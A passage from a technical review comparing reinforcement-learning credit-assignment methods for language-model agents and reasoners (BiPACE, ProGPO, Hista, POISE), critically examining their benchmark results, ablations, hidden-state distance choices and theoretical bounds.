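| WebShop | 7 billion | 75.2 ± 3.8 | 78.5 ± 1.4 | 79.7 ± 3.3 |
| TextCraft | 1.5 billion | 58.3 ± 7.8 | 59.4 ± 8.0 | 65.1 ± 7.0 |
| TextCraft | 7 billion | 87.0 ± 2.4 | 87.5 ± 2.3 | 91.1 ± 2.4 |

TextCraft provides the fairest comparison because Wang and colleagues ran every method on it with the same code, seeds and evaluation. They used three seeds and 12 rollouts per task, and trained the larger model for 50 steps and the smaller one for 100. BiPACE did best at both sizes, but with the smaller model its lead over GiGPO was about as large as either method's standard deviation.

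Wang and colleagues copied the GiGPO and HGPO scores for ALFWorld and WebShop from the original papers, but the conditions differed. On WebShop, BiPACE used 12 rollouts per task and GiGPO used eight. On ALFWorld, both used eight, but BiPACE trained the smaller model for 200 steps instead of 150. BiPACE's learning rate was also half the one in *GAGPO* (2026), which copied GiGPO's settings.

GiGPO's score varies a lot between papers. With the 7-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, *GAGPO* measured 88.8%, while the papers on GraphHCA and RELACE gave 93.8% and 94.3%. BiPACE's lead of 6.3 points could therefore be from about 3 to 8 points, depending on which GiGPO score is used for comparison.

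The BiPACE scores also come from each run's best checkpoint. For the 7-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, the three seeds peaked at 97.7%, 96.1% and 97.7%, each the best of 30 evaluations. These scores are consistent with a validation set of 128 tasks, the size given for the smaller model. If an agent's true success rate were 95%, the best of ten independent evaluations on 128 tasks would average about 97.7%. Successive checkpoints aren't fully independent, so choosing the best one probably raises the score by less than this, but it could still account for much of a two-point difference. *GAGPO* reports final checkpoints, so its scores don't have this advantage.

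*HiPER* (2026) describes a hierarchical method from February that reached this level before BiPACE. It reports 97.4% on ALFWorld with the larger model and 95.3% with the smaller.

On ALFWorld with the larger model, BiPACE's extra computation took 40.7 seconds, or 11.3% of a training step. The extra forward pass took almost all of this time, while clustering and computing credit took half a second. In a comparison with one seed per method, GiGPO needed 1.05 to 1.25 times as many steps as BiPACE to reach the same success rates. At the lower end of that range, BiPACE's extra time per step would cancel the saving from taking fewer steps.

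### How much the hidden states contribute

Wang and colleagues tested the parts separately on ALFWorld with the 7-billion-parameter model, using three seeds for each version.

| Grouping | Credit within the group | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Identical observations (published GiGPO score) | Return minus group average | 90.8 ± 1.3 |
| Hidden states | Return minus cluster average | 93.0 ± 1.3 |
| Hidden states | Diff-peer, actions matched by command | 93.0 ± 1.1 |
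| Hidden states | Diff-peer, actions matched by first eight tokens | 95.8 ± 0.4 |
| Hidden states | Q-style, actions matched by command | 97.1 ± 0.9 |
| Character hash | Q-style, actions matched by command | 95.4 ± 1.2 |

Hidden-state clustering alone scores 93.0%, which is 2.2 points above the published GiGPO score, and the Q-style action comparison adds another 4.1 points. The 4.1-point gain is more reliable because both runs used the same code. The 2.2-point gain comes from comparing a new run with the published score, and 93.0% is within the range that other researchers measured for GiGPO itself.

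The character hash in the last row clusters prompts by the short strings of characters they share, so it depends only on the text, not on the policy. It scored 1.7 points lower than the hidden states, or about two tasks out of 128, which is too small a difference to be certain of with three seeds per version. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to hidden states changing with the policy, but they didn't test a frozen copy of the model or a separate text encoder, and a hash differs from a neural representation in many other ways. They also didn't combine exact observation matching with PACE, so it isn't clear that PACE needs approximate clusters.

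The diff-peer results are harder to explain. Matching actions by command, the more obvious choice, did no better than not comparing actions, while matching by the first eight tokens gained 2.8 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that eight tokens are enough to identify the command, but they prompt the agent to reason before it acts, so the first eight tokens should normally be the start of its reasoning. If many responses start with the same words, the eight-token version often falls back on the leave-one-out baseline. As published, that baseline omits the division by the standard deviation that is used in the version without an action comparison. Some of the gain may therefore come from the scale of the credits instead of from comparing actions.

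The main argument for clustering is that it reduces singletons, which are groups containing only one step. Singletons made up 17.3% of BiGPO's groups early in training and 14.1% by training step 140, compared with 34.2% and 20.7% for GiGPO. The share of steps in singletons is much smaller, however, because other groups contain many steps. Over the first 130 training steps, 27.3% of GiGPO's groups were singletons, but its average group had 7.5 members, so only about 4 to 5% of steps were alone. For BiGPO, the share was under 2%. He and colleagues likewise found that 97% of ALFWorld steps had at least one exact match.

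*Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* (2026) reports that singletons make up 30 to 36% of ALFWorld steps. In other papers, singletons make up a similar share of groups, so this figure is probably also a share of groups rather than steps. The method weights every state by text similarity instead of forming groups.

On ALFWorld, clustering makes a comparison possible for only a few percent of steps. It mostly enlarges groups that already had several members, from 7.5 to 11.7 steps on average. Because each task has only eight rollouts, many of these clusters must contain several steps from the same rollout, which can bias the gradient, as in HGPO.

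PACE gives many steps zero credit. Near the end of training, 41.7% of the clusters with more than one member contained only one action. In these clusters, Q̂ and V̂ are equal, so every member gets zero credit. If the states are equivalent, zero credit is correct, because there is no alternative action to compare and any difference in returns is noise. PACE's gains may therefore come more from removing noise than from giving credit to more steps.

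*GAGPO* supports this explanation without using hidden states. It groups identical observations, estimates each state's value from the group average, and then spreads credit over turns with a GAE-style calculation. With the 7-billion-parameter model, it reached 95.6% on ALFWorld. Replacing the GAE-style calculation with each step's full return lowered the score to 91.2%, a loss about as large as PACE's gain. With the smaller model, GAGPO matched BiPACE's 93.5% on ALFWorld and reached 78.1% on WebShop, compared with BiPACE's 71.9%.

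Simple text comparison can also match observations that differ only in irrelevant details. *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) added unrelated sentences, such as descriptions of outside noise, to every ALFWorld observation and grouped observations whose text was more than 95% similar. The 1.5-billion-parameter agent succeeded on 95.3% of tasks, compared with 95.0% when there were no added sentences and observations were grouped by exact match. Hidden states would be more useful where equivalent situations are described in very different text.

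Search may be such a setting. In Chen and colleagues' KnowGPO experiments, grouping steps by similar retrieved text left 48.2% of them without a match, about ten times the share on ALFWorld. Wang and colleagues didn't test BiPACE on search. On TextCraft, BiGPO cut the share of singleton groups from 50.3% to 22.4%, but Wang and colleagues didn't repeat the ablations there, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the clusters.

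### The bias bound and cosine distance

Wang and colleagues support the clustering with the 2Lε bound on the error of a group average, discussed earlier. The bound requires that no two states in a cluster are more than 2ε apart in MICo distance, and it is weak when the outcome is uncertain. It also doesn't apply directly to BiGPO, which measures cosine distance between hidden states. They acknowledge that they assume the two distances are connected.

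The clusters wouldn't meet the 2ε condition even if cosine distance were the right measure. Two steps on opposite sides of a centre, each at a cosine distance of 0.10 from it, are 0.38 apart, not 0.20, because cosine distance grows roughly with the square of the angle. The centre also moves as steps join, so early members can end up further from it than ε.

Testing the assumption that states in the same cluster have similar values would require sampling continuations from those states and comparing their success rates. Wang and colleagues instead point to the lower singleton rate and the larger number of comparable pairs. Neither measures whether the values are similar, since putting every step of a task in one cluster would also eliminate singletons and produce the most pairs possible.

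The results of varying the radius are also inconclusive. With one seed, success was 94.5%, 97.7%, 96.1% and 94.5% for radii of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20. The largest difference is only about four tasks out of 128, so performance is not very sensitive to the radius in this range.

Wang and colleagues note that the clustering can fail in Sokoban, where nearly identical grids can fill the prompts and all the hidden states may fall into one cluster. Moving a box by one square can make a puzzle unsolvable while barely changing the text. The swapped prices in D are a similar case. A few wrong mergers among otherwise sensible clusters are harder to detect than a single giant cluster.

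### Choosing the layer

To choose a layer for the smaller model, Wang and colleagues ran it on synthetic ALFWorld data from six task families, such as heating or cleaning an object. They trained a linear probe on the hidden states from each of seven layers to identify the task family. They chose the layer with the highest probe accuracy among those that produced at least five clusters and a reasonable share of singletons.

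Layer 27, the last layer they tested, had the highest probe accuracy, 81.2%, but produced only four clusters. They chose layer 16, which had 80.8% accuracy and produced 12 clusters. Five of the seven layers scored between 78% and 82%, so the choice depended more on the number of clusters than on probe accuracy.

Task family also has little to do with how BiGPO uses the vectors, because BiGPO clusters only rollouts of the same task, which all belong to the same family. A layer could identify the family perfectly and still give nearly the same vector to an agent holding the egg and one that hasn't found it. The probe would favour that layer over one that separates the two agents well but identifies the family poorly, although the second layer would be more useful for credit assignment. A more relevant test would measure how well each layer's distances between states from a single task predict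 differences in their Monte Carlo values. The Hista experiments led to different conclusions about layer and distance.

The radius raises a similar problem. In the calibration, a radius of 0.10 put all the smaller model's states in one cluster, so Wang and colleagues used 0.05 on ALFWorld, but they used 0.10 on TextCraft with the same model and layer. TextCraft's prompts are different and may be further apart, though its published cluster statistics cover only the larger model. The layer and radius also stay fixed while training changes the hidden states.

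### Using hidden states only for values

In ProGPO, Fan and Liu use hidden states more cautiously, only to improve estimates of a state's value. They compare actions only when the observations match exactly. If fewer than three steps share an observation, the value estimate also includes the returns of the five steps with the closest last-layer vectors. The weights of these neighbours add up to one, so together they count as much as one exact match. A misleading neighbour can distort the estimated change in value between states, but it can't cause ProGPO to compare actions taken under different observations.

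On ALFWorld with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, adding neighbours raised the success rate from 87.5% to 92.2%. In a version that also weighted estimates by their reliability, it rose from 90.6% to 96.9%. These figures come from training rollouts at the last update, and the complete method scored 90.1% in the main evaluation. Fan and Liu acknowledge that close hidden states don't guarantee similar expected returns. They also didn't compare these neighbours with randomly chosen steps from the same task, so some of the gain may come from averaging more returns.

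## Averaging rewards over nearby hidden states

ProGPO uses neighbouring hidden states only when it has too few exact matches. Hista, which Chen and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, uses neighbours for every estimate. They developed it for written reasoning because their number-matching rule, Numca, does no better than the group average on questions with few useful numbers. Hista estimates a state's value without clustering, by averaging the final rewards of the states closest to it and giving closer states more weight.

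### From hidden states to a value estimate

Hista starts with the last-layer hidden states of a finished rollout, one vector per token. It takes them from the forward pass that the training software already runs to calculate the tokens' probabilities. To shorten the sequence, Hista computes a running average, in which each new value is 0.7 times the previous one plus 0.3 times the current token's vector, and keeps every fifth value. The latest five tokens contribute about 83% of the weight in each kept value.

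Hista then picks a state after every 50 kept vectors, which is every 250 tokens. It represents each state by all the vectors kept up to that point, so a state 1,000 tokens into the text is a list of 200 vectors. BiPACE uses a single vector for each state.

The distance between two such lists X and Y, where X is the longer, is called MinDistance:

MD(X, Y) = Σᵢ minⱼ ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖.

MinDistance pairs each vector in the longer list with the closest vector in the shorter list and adds up the distances. If the vectors were single numbers, the lists (1, 4, 6) and (1, 5) would have a MinDistance of 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. The pairs don't have to be in the same order, so two rollouts that do the same calculations at different points can still be close.

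For each state, Hista finds the 66 nearest states from the same prompt and weights their final rewards by inverse distance:

V̂(s) = Σ ωᵢrᵢ / Σ ωᵢ, where ωᵢ = 1 / MD(s, sᵢ).

This estimate is the baseline, so the advantage is R − V̂(s). With a 14-billion-parameter model, the whole calculation increased the average training step time from 20.5 to 21.1 seconds.

We can illustrate the formula with the four rollouts, using A's setup as the state, the other three setups as its neighbours, and made-up distances.

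| Neighbour | MinDistance from A's setup | Weight | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's setup | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| C's setup | 4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| D's setup | 8 | 1/8 | 0 |

The weighted estimate is (1/2) / (7/8) = 4/7, or about 0.57. The plain average of the three rewards is 1/3, which is further from the true value of 2/3 assumed earlier. With the weighted estimate, A's correct algebra gets a credit of 1 − 4/7 = 3/7, compared with a true advantage of 1/3.

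The estimate depends only on the ratios between distances. If D's setup is 8 away from each of the other three, its estimated value is 2/3, the same as at a distance of 1, although its true value is 0. BiPACE would leave such a state alone in its cluster and give it no step-level credit, whereas Hista always produces an estimate and doesn't indicate how far away the neighbours were. All states from one rollout also share one reward, so with eight rollouts, 66 neighbours provide at most eight independent outcomes.

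### Accuracy of the estimates

The next table shows Chen and colleagues' main results on SVEB, as mean absolute errors, for a 3-billion-parameter model. The group average, critic, Numca and Hista all use 40 rollouts per problem. The critic shown is the one trained on the benchmark's own data.

| Part of SVEB | Group average | Critic | Numca | Hista | One fresh continuation | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
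| Number-heavy mathematics | 0.175 | 0.159 | 0.132 | 0.142 | 0.223 | 0.133 | 0.111 |
| General mathematics | 0.208 | 0.187 | 0.194 | 0.145 | 0.235 | 0.160 | 0.121 |
| Science | 0.215 | 0.198 | 0.217 | 0.173 | 0.272 | 0.188 | 0.134 |
| General questions | 0.202 | 0.185 | 0.200 | 0.157 | 0.283 | 0.139 | 0.114 |
| Programming | 0.157 | 0.144 | 0.154 | 0.119 | 0.162 | 0.113 | 0.083 |

Hista has a lower error than the group average and the critic on all five parts. On general mathematics, its error is 0.145, compared with 0.208 for the group average and 0.160 for two fresh continuations from the state. Two continuations are more accurate than Hista on three of the five parts, and three continuations are more accurate on all five. But Hista needs no new text, because it reuses rollouts already generated during training.

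Hista also improved on the group average with nine other models from the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families, on all five parts, by between 0.002 and 0.084. With the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, however, a single fresh continuation had a lower error than Hista on number-heavy mathematics (0.062 compared with 0.093). An error that low means that most of the sampled states led almost always to success or almost always to failure. One more attempt from such a state gives nearly the right value, so averaging over neighbours makes the estimate worse by mixing in the values of other states.

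All these results use 40 rollouts per problem. Training groups are often smaller, and with fewer rollouts the nearest neighbours are further away, so the errors during training may be larger.

### Training results

Chen and colleagues added Hista to DAPO, GSPO and CISPO, three successors of GRPO that mainly change how updates are clipped and weighted. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 base models trained on MATH. The average covers eight mathematics benchmarks, of which MATH-500 is the closest to the training data.

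| Model size | Algorithm | Average | Average with Hista | MATH-500 | MATH-500 with Hista |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | DAPO | 19.6 | 21.2 | 28.4 | 32.5 |
| 1.5 billion | DAPO | 37.3 | 38.0 | 57.6 | 55.8 |
| 1.5 billion | GSPO | 37.9 | 37.7 | 57.0 | 55.8 |
| 1.5 billion | CISPO | 37.8 | 38.7 | 54.0 | 58.2 |
| 3 billion | DAPO | 45.2 | 45.8 | 66.0 | 65.6 |
| 3 billion | CISPO | 44.4 | 45.0 | 64.4 | 62.0 |
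| 7 billion | DAPO | 53.1 | 53.6 | 75.4 | 72.6 |
| 7 billion | CISPO | 52.4 | 52.9 | 76.4 | 74.2 |
| 14 billion | DAPO | 57.2 | 58.3 | 77.6 | 78.0 |

Hista raised the average in eight of the nine comparisons, but by no more than 1.6 points. It lowered the MATH-500 score in six of the nine. Chen and colleagues attribute the loss with GSPO to a conflict between Hista's token-level values and GSPO's treatment of the whole response as one unit.

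Some of the average gains depend heavily on one small benchmark, the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions (AMC). This benchmark accounts for about 70% of the gain at 14 billion parameters. In the 7-billion-parameter CISPO run, Hista raised the AMC score by 5.6 points, while the other seven scores fell by 0.2 points on average.

In further runs on a mixture of mathematics, science, general questions and programming, Hista raised scores in all seven comparisons that used instruction-tuned models, by 0.2 to 1.7 points. In some of these, training without Hista achieved little. At 14 billion parameters, DAPO alone raised the model's average only from 60.1% to 60.3%, and adding Hista brought it to 61.0%. A 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 60.3% with DAPO and 61.4% with Hista. Hista changed the scores of Qwen3 base models by +2.3 points at 0.6 billion parameters, −0.4 at 1.7 billion,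 +1.3 at 4 billion and +1.5 at 8 billion. Chen and colleagues attribute the one loss to randomness in training and to benchmarks that differ from the training data.

Hista raised the average in 19 of 21 comparisons, and the median change across all 21 was 0.9 points. The paper doesn't report variation between repeated runs, so any single difference of this size could be chance. The consistent direction is better evidence that Hista helps a little.

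A small gain is plausible even if the estimates are accurate. In the example, even a perfect critic explained only 1/3 of the variance after the setup, and Hista can't remove the remaining randomness either. Hista also uses the reward-minus-value formula, so it still penalises C's sound setup.

### Layer and distance

Hista and BiPACE both assume that nearby hidden states have similar values. BiPACE measures nearness by cosine distance, at a layer chosen for each model. Hista uses the last layer and Euclidean distance, which also depends on the vectors' lengths.

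Chen and colleagues varied these choices on number-heavy mathematics with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The choice of layer hardly affected the error, which was 0.142, 0.144, 0.141, 0.146 and 0.142 for layers 1, 2, 3, 6 and 10, counting back from the last. This shows that the last ten layers are about equally good for Hista. But the test didn't include the twelfth-to-last layer, which BiPACE uses for a model of the same size, or reach the middle of the network, so it doesn't show whether BiPACE needs its calibration.

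The choice of distance measure mattered much more. Replacing Euclidean distance with cosine distance raised the error from 0.142 to 0.226. This was worse than the group average, which ignores hidden states and had an error of 0.178 for this model. Keeping Euclidean distance but comparing only vectors at the same position in both rollouts gave an error of 0.208, also worse than the group average.

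This doesn't prove that cosine distance is wrong for BiPACE. For vectors scaled to length 1,

Euclidean distance = √(2 × cosine distance),

so the change to cosine distance did two things at once. It discarded the vectors' lengths, and it squared the differences in direction. If all the unmatched vectors of one neighbour are half as far away as those of another, Euclidean distance gives that neighbour twice the weight, but cosine distance gives it four times the weight. The estimate then rests on fewer states. Scaling the vectors to length 1 and keeping Euclidean distance would separate the two effects. BiPACE doesn't weight by inverse distance at all. It only checks whether a distance is below a threshold, and for a single pair of vectors, squaring doesn't change which neighbour is closest.

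The two methods also compare different kinds of text. BiPACE compares prompts that an agent framework rebuilds for each turn, with the last token coming just before the agent acts. Hista compares stretches of reasoning that may stop mid-sentence, so a single vector may depend strongly on the last few words. Running Wang and colleagues' representation on SVEB would test this, but neither paper compares the two.

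Hista's other settings made little difference. Without smoothing or compression, the error was 0.140, compared with 0.142 for the default. Picking a state after every 10, 25, 50, 100 or 150 kept vectors gave errors between 0.142 and 0.148. Keeping only every 25th vector was worse, at 0.151 or more. These comparisons used one model and one part of SVEB, and the default error differs from the 0.132 reported for the same model elsewhere in the paper, so differences of a few thousandths mean little.

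### Does closeness imply equal rewards?

Chen and colleagues offer two theorems in support of Hista. The first states that the probability of two states receiving the same final reward is inversely proportional to their MinDistance, at every layer:

P(R₁ = R₂) ∝ 1 / MD(X₁, X₂).

As written, the formula fails for identical states, because their MinDistance is zero and the resulting probability is infinite. Two continuations from the sound setup m actually receive the same reward with probability 5/9, since the MICo distance from m to itself is 4/9. Two states that are certain to succeed always receive the same reward, however different their texts are.

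The proof establishes something much weaker. It assumes that the model gives its answer in a single token, at the same position in both continuations. It then follows the difference between the two continuations through the network and limits how much each operation can enlarge it. This leads to a lower bound of the form

P(R₁ = R₂) ≥ Σⱼ P₁(j)² − K₀ − Σₗ Kₗ MD(X₁ˡ, X₂ˡ).

Here P₁(j) is the probability that the first continuation gives answer token j, X₁ˡ and X₂ˡ are the two states' vectors at layer l, and K₀ and Kₗ are constants. The bound falls linearly as MinDistance grows and sets no upper limit on the probability, so distant states could agree as often as close ones without contradicting it.

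The constants make even this bound uninformative. The difference can grow at every layer, so Kₗ contains a product of factors from all later layers. Each factor includes the sizes of the layer's weight matrices, the length of the text, and 1/√ε, where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A typical ε of 10⁻⁶ makes 1/√ε equal to 1,000, and the product runs over dozens of layers. K₀ contains similar products and an allowance for tokens the model hasn't written yet, so it isn't zero even when the two states are identical. These constants put the lower bound far below zero, where every probability satisfies it.

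The extension to states of different lengths also contains an error. The proof builds an artificial state from the shorter one, bounds how often each real state's reward agrees with the artificial state's, and adds the two bounds. If two events have probabilities of at least a and b, both occur with probability at least a + b − 1, but the proof omits the −1. With a = b = 0.6, it would guarantee agreement with probability at least 1.2, when the correct lower bound is 0.2.

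Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the single-token assumption excludes open-ended programming, although Hista reduced the error there too. The measured errors are therefore the main evidence that closeness in hidden states carries information about value, and the theorem adds little to them.

### Does weighting reduce bias?

The second theorem compares Hista's weighted average with the plain average over all sampled states, and concludes that weighting never increases the absolute bias. Let X be the value of a randomly chosen state minus the value of the state being estimated, and let W be the weight that state receives. The plain average then has a bias of E[X], and the weighted average has a bias of

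E[X] + Cov(W, X) / E[W].

This decomposition is correct and useful. If the plain average is too high, weighting helps when it favours states with lower values, which makes the covariance negative.

The theorem then assumes that the correction is either zero or opposite in sign to E[X], and at most twice as large in magnitude. These are exactly the cases in which adding the correction to E[X] does not increase its absolute value, which is the theorem's conclusion. The theorem therefore restates what Hista needs without showing that hidden states provide it.

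The three-neighbour example shows both possibilities. The true values of the setups in B, C and D are 2/3, 2/3 and 0, so their plain average is 4/9, which is 2/9 below A's true value. With distances of 2, 4 and 8, the expected weighted average is 4/7, and the bias shrinks to about −0.10. But D's setup could easily be the closest to A's, since their equations differ only in the order of two digits. If the distances of B and D are swapped, the expected weighted average falls to 2/7 and the bias grows to about −0.38. The weighted average is then further from A's true value than the plain average is, so the assumption fails.

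Chen and colleagues suggest that a scaling parameter could keep the correction from becoming too large. The parameter would not fix a correction with the wrong sign. Lower bias also doesn't guarantee lower error, because concentrating the weight on a few states makes the estimate noisier.

### When each rollout is its own neighbourhood

A representation can also separate states too much. Suppose the hidden states of A, B, C and D are so far apart that each state is close only to others from the same rollout. The estimated value after each setup is then that rollout's own final reward, so the credits are the same as when a method matches only identical text. The setups get +1/2 in A and B and −1/2 in C and D, and every second step gets 0, including C's arithmetic slip. In a long rollout, everything after the first sampled state would get no credit, so the model couldn't learn from a mistake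 made 5,000 tokens in.

Chen and colleagues use this case to explain why Hista sometimes does worse than DAPO. They consider four rollouts, two correct and two wrong, whose states are well separated. Hista gives the first intermediate state of a correct rollout a high value because every observed continuation from it succeeded, and later steps receive a weaker signal. They interpret this as an emphasis on "key reasoning steps", with less complete coverage than DAPO's uniform credit. But the first step gets the credit because the rollouts separate there, and nothing in the case makes it a key step. The same would happen if every rollout began with a harmless choice of wording.

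### A rollout's own outcome in its baseline

This failure can occur only if a state's neighbours include other states from the same rollout. If Hista left these states out, even an isolated state would take its estimate from other rollouts. Hista does seem to include them, since it is described as measuring the distance from each state to "every other state" with the same prompt, with no exception for the state's own rollout.

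A state's nearest neighbors are likely to include other states from the same rollout. Two states from one rollout share all the text up to the earlier state, and their vectors for that text are identical, so only the later state's extra vectors add to the MinDistance. A state from another rollout shares only the prompt, so nearly all its vectors add to the distance.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. It assumes eight rollouts of 4,000 tokens, with 16 sampled states each, and that every vector without an exact match is equally far from its closest counterpart. A rollout's own states would then have about an eighth of the total weight for its first sampled state, about 45% for a state halfway through, and half for its last. Real distances vary, so these numbers only indicate the possible scale.

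If the rollout's own states have a share w of the weight, the advantage becomes

R − V̂(s) = (1 − w)(R − V̂ₒ),

where V̂ₒ is the estimate from the other rollouts alone. In the three-neighbour case, suppose a later state of A, at a distance of 1, takes D's place. The weights are now 1 for A's own state, 1/2 for B and 1/4 for C, and the estimate rises from 4/7 to 6/7. A's correct algebra gets a credit of 1/7. With B and C alone, it would have got 1/3, which is the true advantage.

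The neighbours include later states, so w depends partly on what the model writes after the action. The estimate then breaks the rule that a baseline mustn't depend on the sampled action or its consequences, and the gradient can be biased. For example, a failed rollout that ends by repeating itself adds vectors that closely match earlier ones, which raises w and shrinks the penalty for failure. If w depended only on the text before the action, the averaging would only shrink some steps' credit, as small state groups do in GiGPO.

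The same leak would improve the score on SVEB. A rollout's outcome is a fair sample of what happens after any state in it, so including that outcome makes the value estimate more accurate, even though it spoils the baseline. In the example, always estimating 1/2 gives an average absolute error of 1/4 after the setup. Averaging 1/2 with the rollout's own outcome, with weights of two thirds and one third, reduces the error to 1/6 without using hidden states. If the 40 rollouts used for estimation include those that supplied SVEB's test states, this effect could explain some of Hista's advantage over the group average.

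One ablation result would fit that explanation. When Hista compares only vectors at the same position, two states from the same rollout are at distance zero over the text they share. States from the same rollout would then get all the weight, and the estimate would equal that rollout's own outcome. That version's error was 0.208, close to the 0.194 of a single fresh continuation for the same model. This evidence is only suggestive because the formula for that version doesn't specify how it handles states of different lengths.

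The standard remedy is a leave-one-out baseline, and RLHF Book's *Lecture 4* gives code for it. The equivalent for Hista is to exclude all states from the same rollout before choosing a state's nearest neighbours. A state with no close neighbours in other rollouts would then get a poor estimate, but this would only add noise to the gradient. Chen and colleagues have put the benchmark data and sampled rollouts on Hugging Face. Researchers could use them to measure how much of Hista's accuracy remains without a rollout's own states, and compare the result with a simple mix of the group average and the rollout's own outcome.

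## Value probes and hidden-state divergence

In training, a probe can also estimate reward from hidden states, and the distances between hidden states can determine which tokens an update changes most. POISE (Policy Optimization with Internal State Value Estimation), a 2026 method by Choi and colleagues, uses a probe to estimate the value of the prompt. SHEAR (Span-level Hidden state Enabled Advantage Reweighting), from April 2026, keeps GRPO's baseline and uses the distances to adjust the strength of the update from token to token.

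### The cost of large groups

A group average becomes more accurate as the group grows, but every extra rollout of one prompt takes compute that could have gone to another prompt. Choi and colleagues express this trade-off in a formula. If a batch contains B rollouts in total, with m from each prompt, the covariance of the gradient estimate ĝ is

Cov(ĝ) = (1/B) Σ_w + (m/B) Σ_b.

Σ_w measures how much the gradient varies between rollouts of the same prompt, and Σ_b measures how much the average gradient varies between prompts. Averaging m rollouts of one prompt leaves a covariance of Σ_w/m + Σ_b, because extra rollouts of the same prompt don't reduce the variation between prompts. Averaging over the B/m prompts then multiplies this by m/B. For example, if Σ_w is 4 and Σ_b is 1 in some direction, the average gradient over a batch of 64 rollouts has a variance of 5/64 (0.08) with one rollout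 per prompt and 12/64 (0.19) with eight.

The formula holds the baseline fixed, but in GRPO a larger group also improves the baseline, which lowers Σ_w. The formula alone therefore doesn't show that GRPO should use small groups. A better baseline can't reduce Σ_b, because an unbiased baseline leaves each prompt's average gradient unchanged. Only more prompts can reduce the noise from Σ_b, so a good baseline that needs few rollouts would be valuable.

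Choi and colleagues checked the effect on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model by comparing eight rollouts per prompt with one, using the same fixed baselines for both. The estimated gradient variance was higher with eight rollouts at all 20 training steps. The gap was larger when the prompts came from several subjects than when they were all mathematics.

### How POISE predicts a baseline

POISE samples two rollouts per prompt. For each rollout, the probe receives averaged layer-19 hidden states from the end of the prompt and from the end of the reasoning. It also receives the model's average uncertainty about the next token, measured separately over the whole response, the reasoning and the answer. For Qwen3-4B, this input totals 5,123 numbers.

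The probe is a ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. The penalty matters because POISE fits the probe to about 4,096 recent examples, fewer than the number of weights in the probe. For the first 16 training steps, while it collects examples, POISE uses the other rollout's reward as the baseline.

The probe's training target for rollout i is the average reward of the other rollouts from the same prompt:

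V̂₋ᵢ(x) = (1/(K − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} rⱼ.

During training K is 2, so the target is the other rollout's reward. If the pair is A and C, the probe learns to predict 0 from A's hidden states and 1 from C's. These targets are very noisy, but over many prompts the regression learns their average, which is the value of the prompt. If the target were each rollout's own reward, the probe would learn to recognise correct reasoning instead.

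This choice of target doesn't make the prediction a valid baseline for the same rollout, because its inputs still come from that rollout's text. Successful reasoning on a hard prompt may resemble reasoning on an easy one, for example. The probe would then predict a higher value after a success and shrink its advantage. POISE therefore exchanges the two predictions:

A₁ = R₁ − g(φ₂), A₂ = R₂ − g(φ₁).

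Here g is the probe and φᵢ are the inputs from rollout i. Given the prompt, the second rollout is independent of the first, so the probe's prediction from the second can serve as an unbiased baseline for the first. In a mathematics experiment with Qwen3-4B, this version scored 50.1%, while one that used each rollout's own inputs scored 40.7%.

The published update breaks the guarantee because, as in GRPO, it divides each rollout's contribution by the rollout's length. Length depends on the response, so the baseline term no longer averages to exactly zero, whichever rollout the baseline comes from.

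With two rollouts, RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) uses each rollout's reward as the baseline for the other, so in the example the pair A and C gets advantages of +1 and −1, and the pair A and B gets 0 and 0. With a perfect prediction of V(x) = 1/2, POISE gives every success an advantage of +1/2 and every failure −1/2. The expected advantages are the same under both methods, but POISE reduces their variance from 1/2 to 1/4.

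Every token of C still gets −1/2, including those in its sound setup. POISE estimates only the value of the prompt, so it doesn't divide credit within a rollout. It uses the reasoning only to estimate more accurately how often the model solves that prompt. Choi and colleagues leave token-level credit to future work. Venkatraman and colleagues also use other rollouts to improve a baseline, but they give the rollouts and their rewards to a critic that predicts a value at every token.

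### POISE and full critics

Choi and colleagues compared the probe with a critic as large as the policy, training both on the same 4,096 examples. They tested the predictions on new prompts against the average reward of eight rollouts. Across four models and five datasets, the probe had a lower mean absolute error in 16 of 20 comparisons and a higher correlation in 18. For Qwen3-4B on competition mathematics, the probe had an error of 0.141 and a correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.262 and 0.68 for the critic.

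The critic received only the prompt, whereas the probe also received an attempt at solving it. In a separate test on the same kind of problems, a probe restricted to the prompt's hidden states had a correlation of 0.57 and an error of 0.234, both lower than the critic's, though the error was only slightly lower. A probe restricted to the reasoning's hidden states had a correlation of 0.82. Much of the probe's advantage over the critic therefore seems to come from having an attempt as input, which is also why POISE needs a second rollout.

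The critic may also have been undertrained. *S3AC* (2026), which presents a method for training full critics, reports that a new output head produces much larger gradients than the rest of the network. If clipping the total gradient norm then scales all the gradients down, the rest of the network learns very little. *S3AC* raises the clipping limit from 1 to 10, but the critic in the prediction test used a limit of 1. That critic was also trained on only 4,096 examples, which is few for a whole language model. The critic that Li and colleagues studied was trained on more than a hundred times as many.

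The training comparison used 92,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and table reading. The table shows the average percentage score on 17 benchmarks. PPO used λ = 1, so its critic served only as a baseline.

| Method | Rollouts per prompt | Qwen3-4B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 50.2 | 34.8 |
| RLOO | 2 | 56.4 | 48.3 |
| DAPO | 8 | 56.8 | 48.0 |
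| PPO | 1 | 57.2 | 49.3 |
| POISE | 2 | 58.1 | 49.9 |

POISE beats RLOO by 1.7 and 1.6 points, and this is the most controlled comparison because the two methods differ only in their baseline. RLOO roughly matches DAPO even though RLOO's baseline is much noisier, which is consistent with the argument for using more prompts.

POISE's lead over PPO is less secure. On Qwen3-4B, the lead comes entirely from two logic benchmarks, where POISE averages 22.3% and PPO 13.5%. PPO is ahead by about 0.2 points on the other 15 benchmarks. The reported scores also include no measure of variation between runs. The stronger case for POISE is that it performs about as well as PPO without training a second large model.

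### Critics at every token

A probe can also predict value throughout a response. If it reads the hidden state just before each token, it needs no second rollout.

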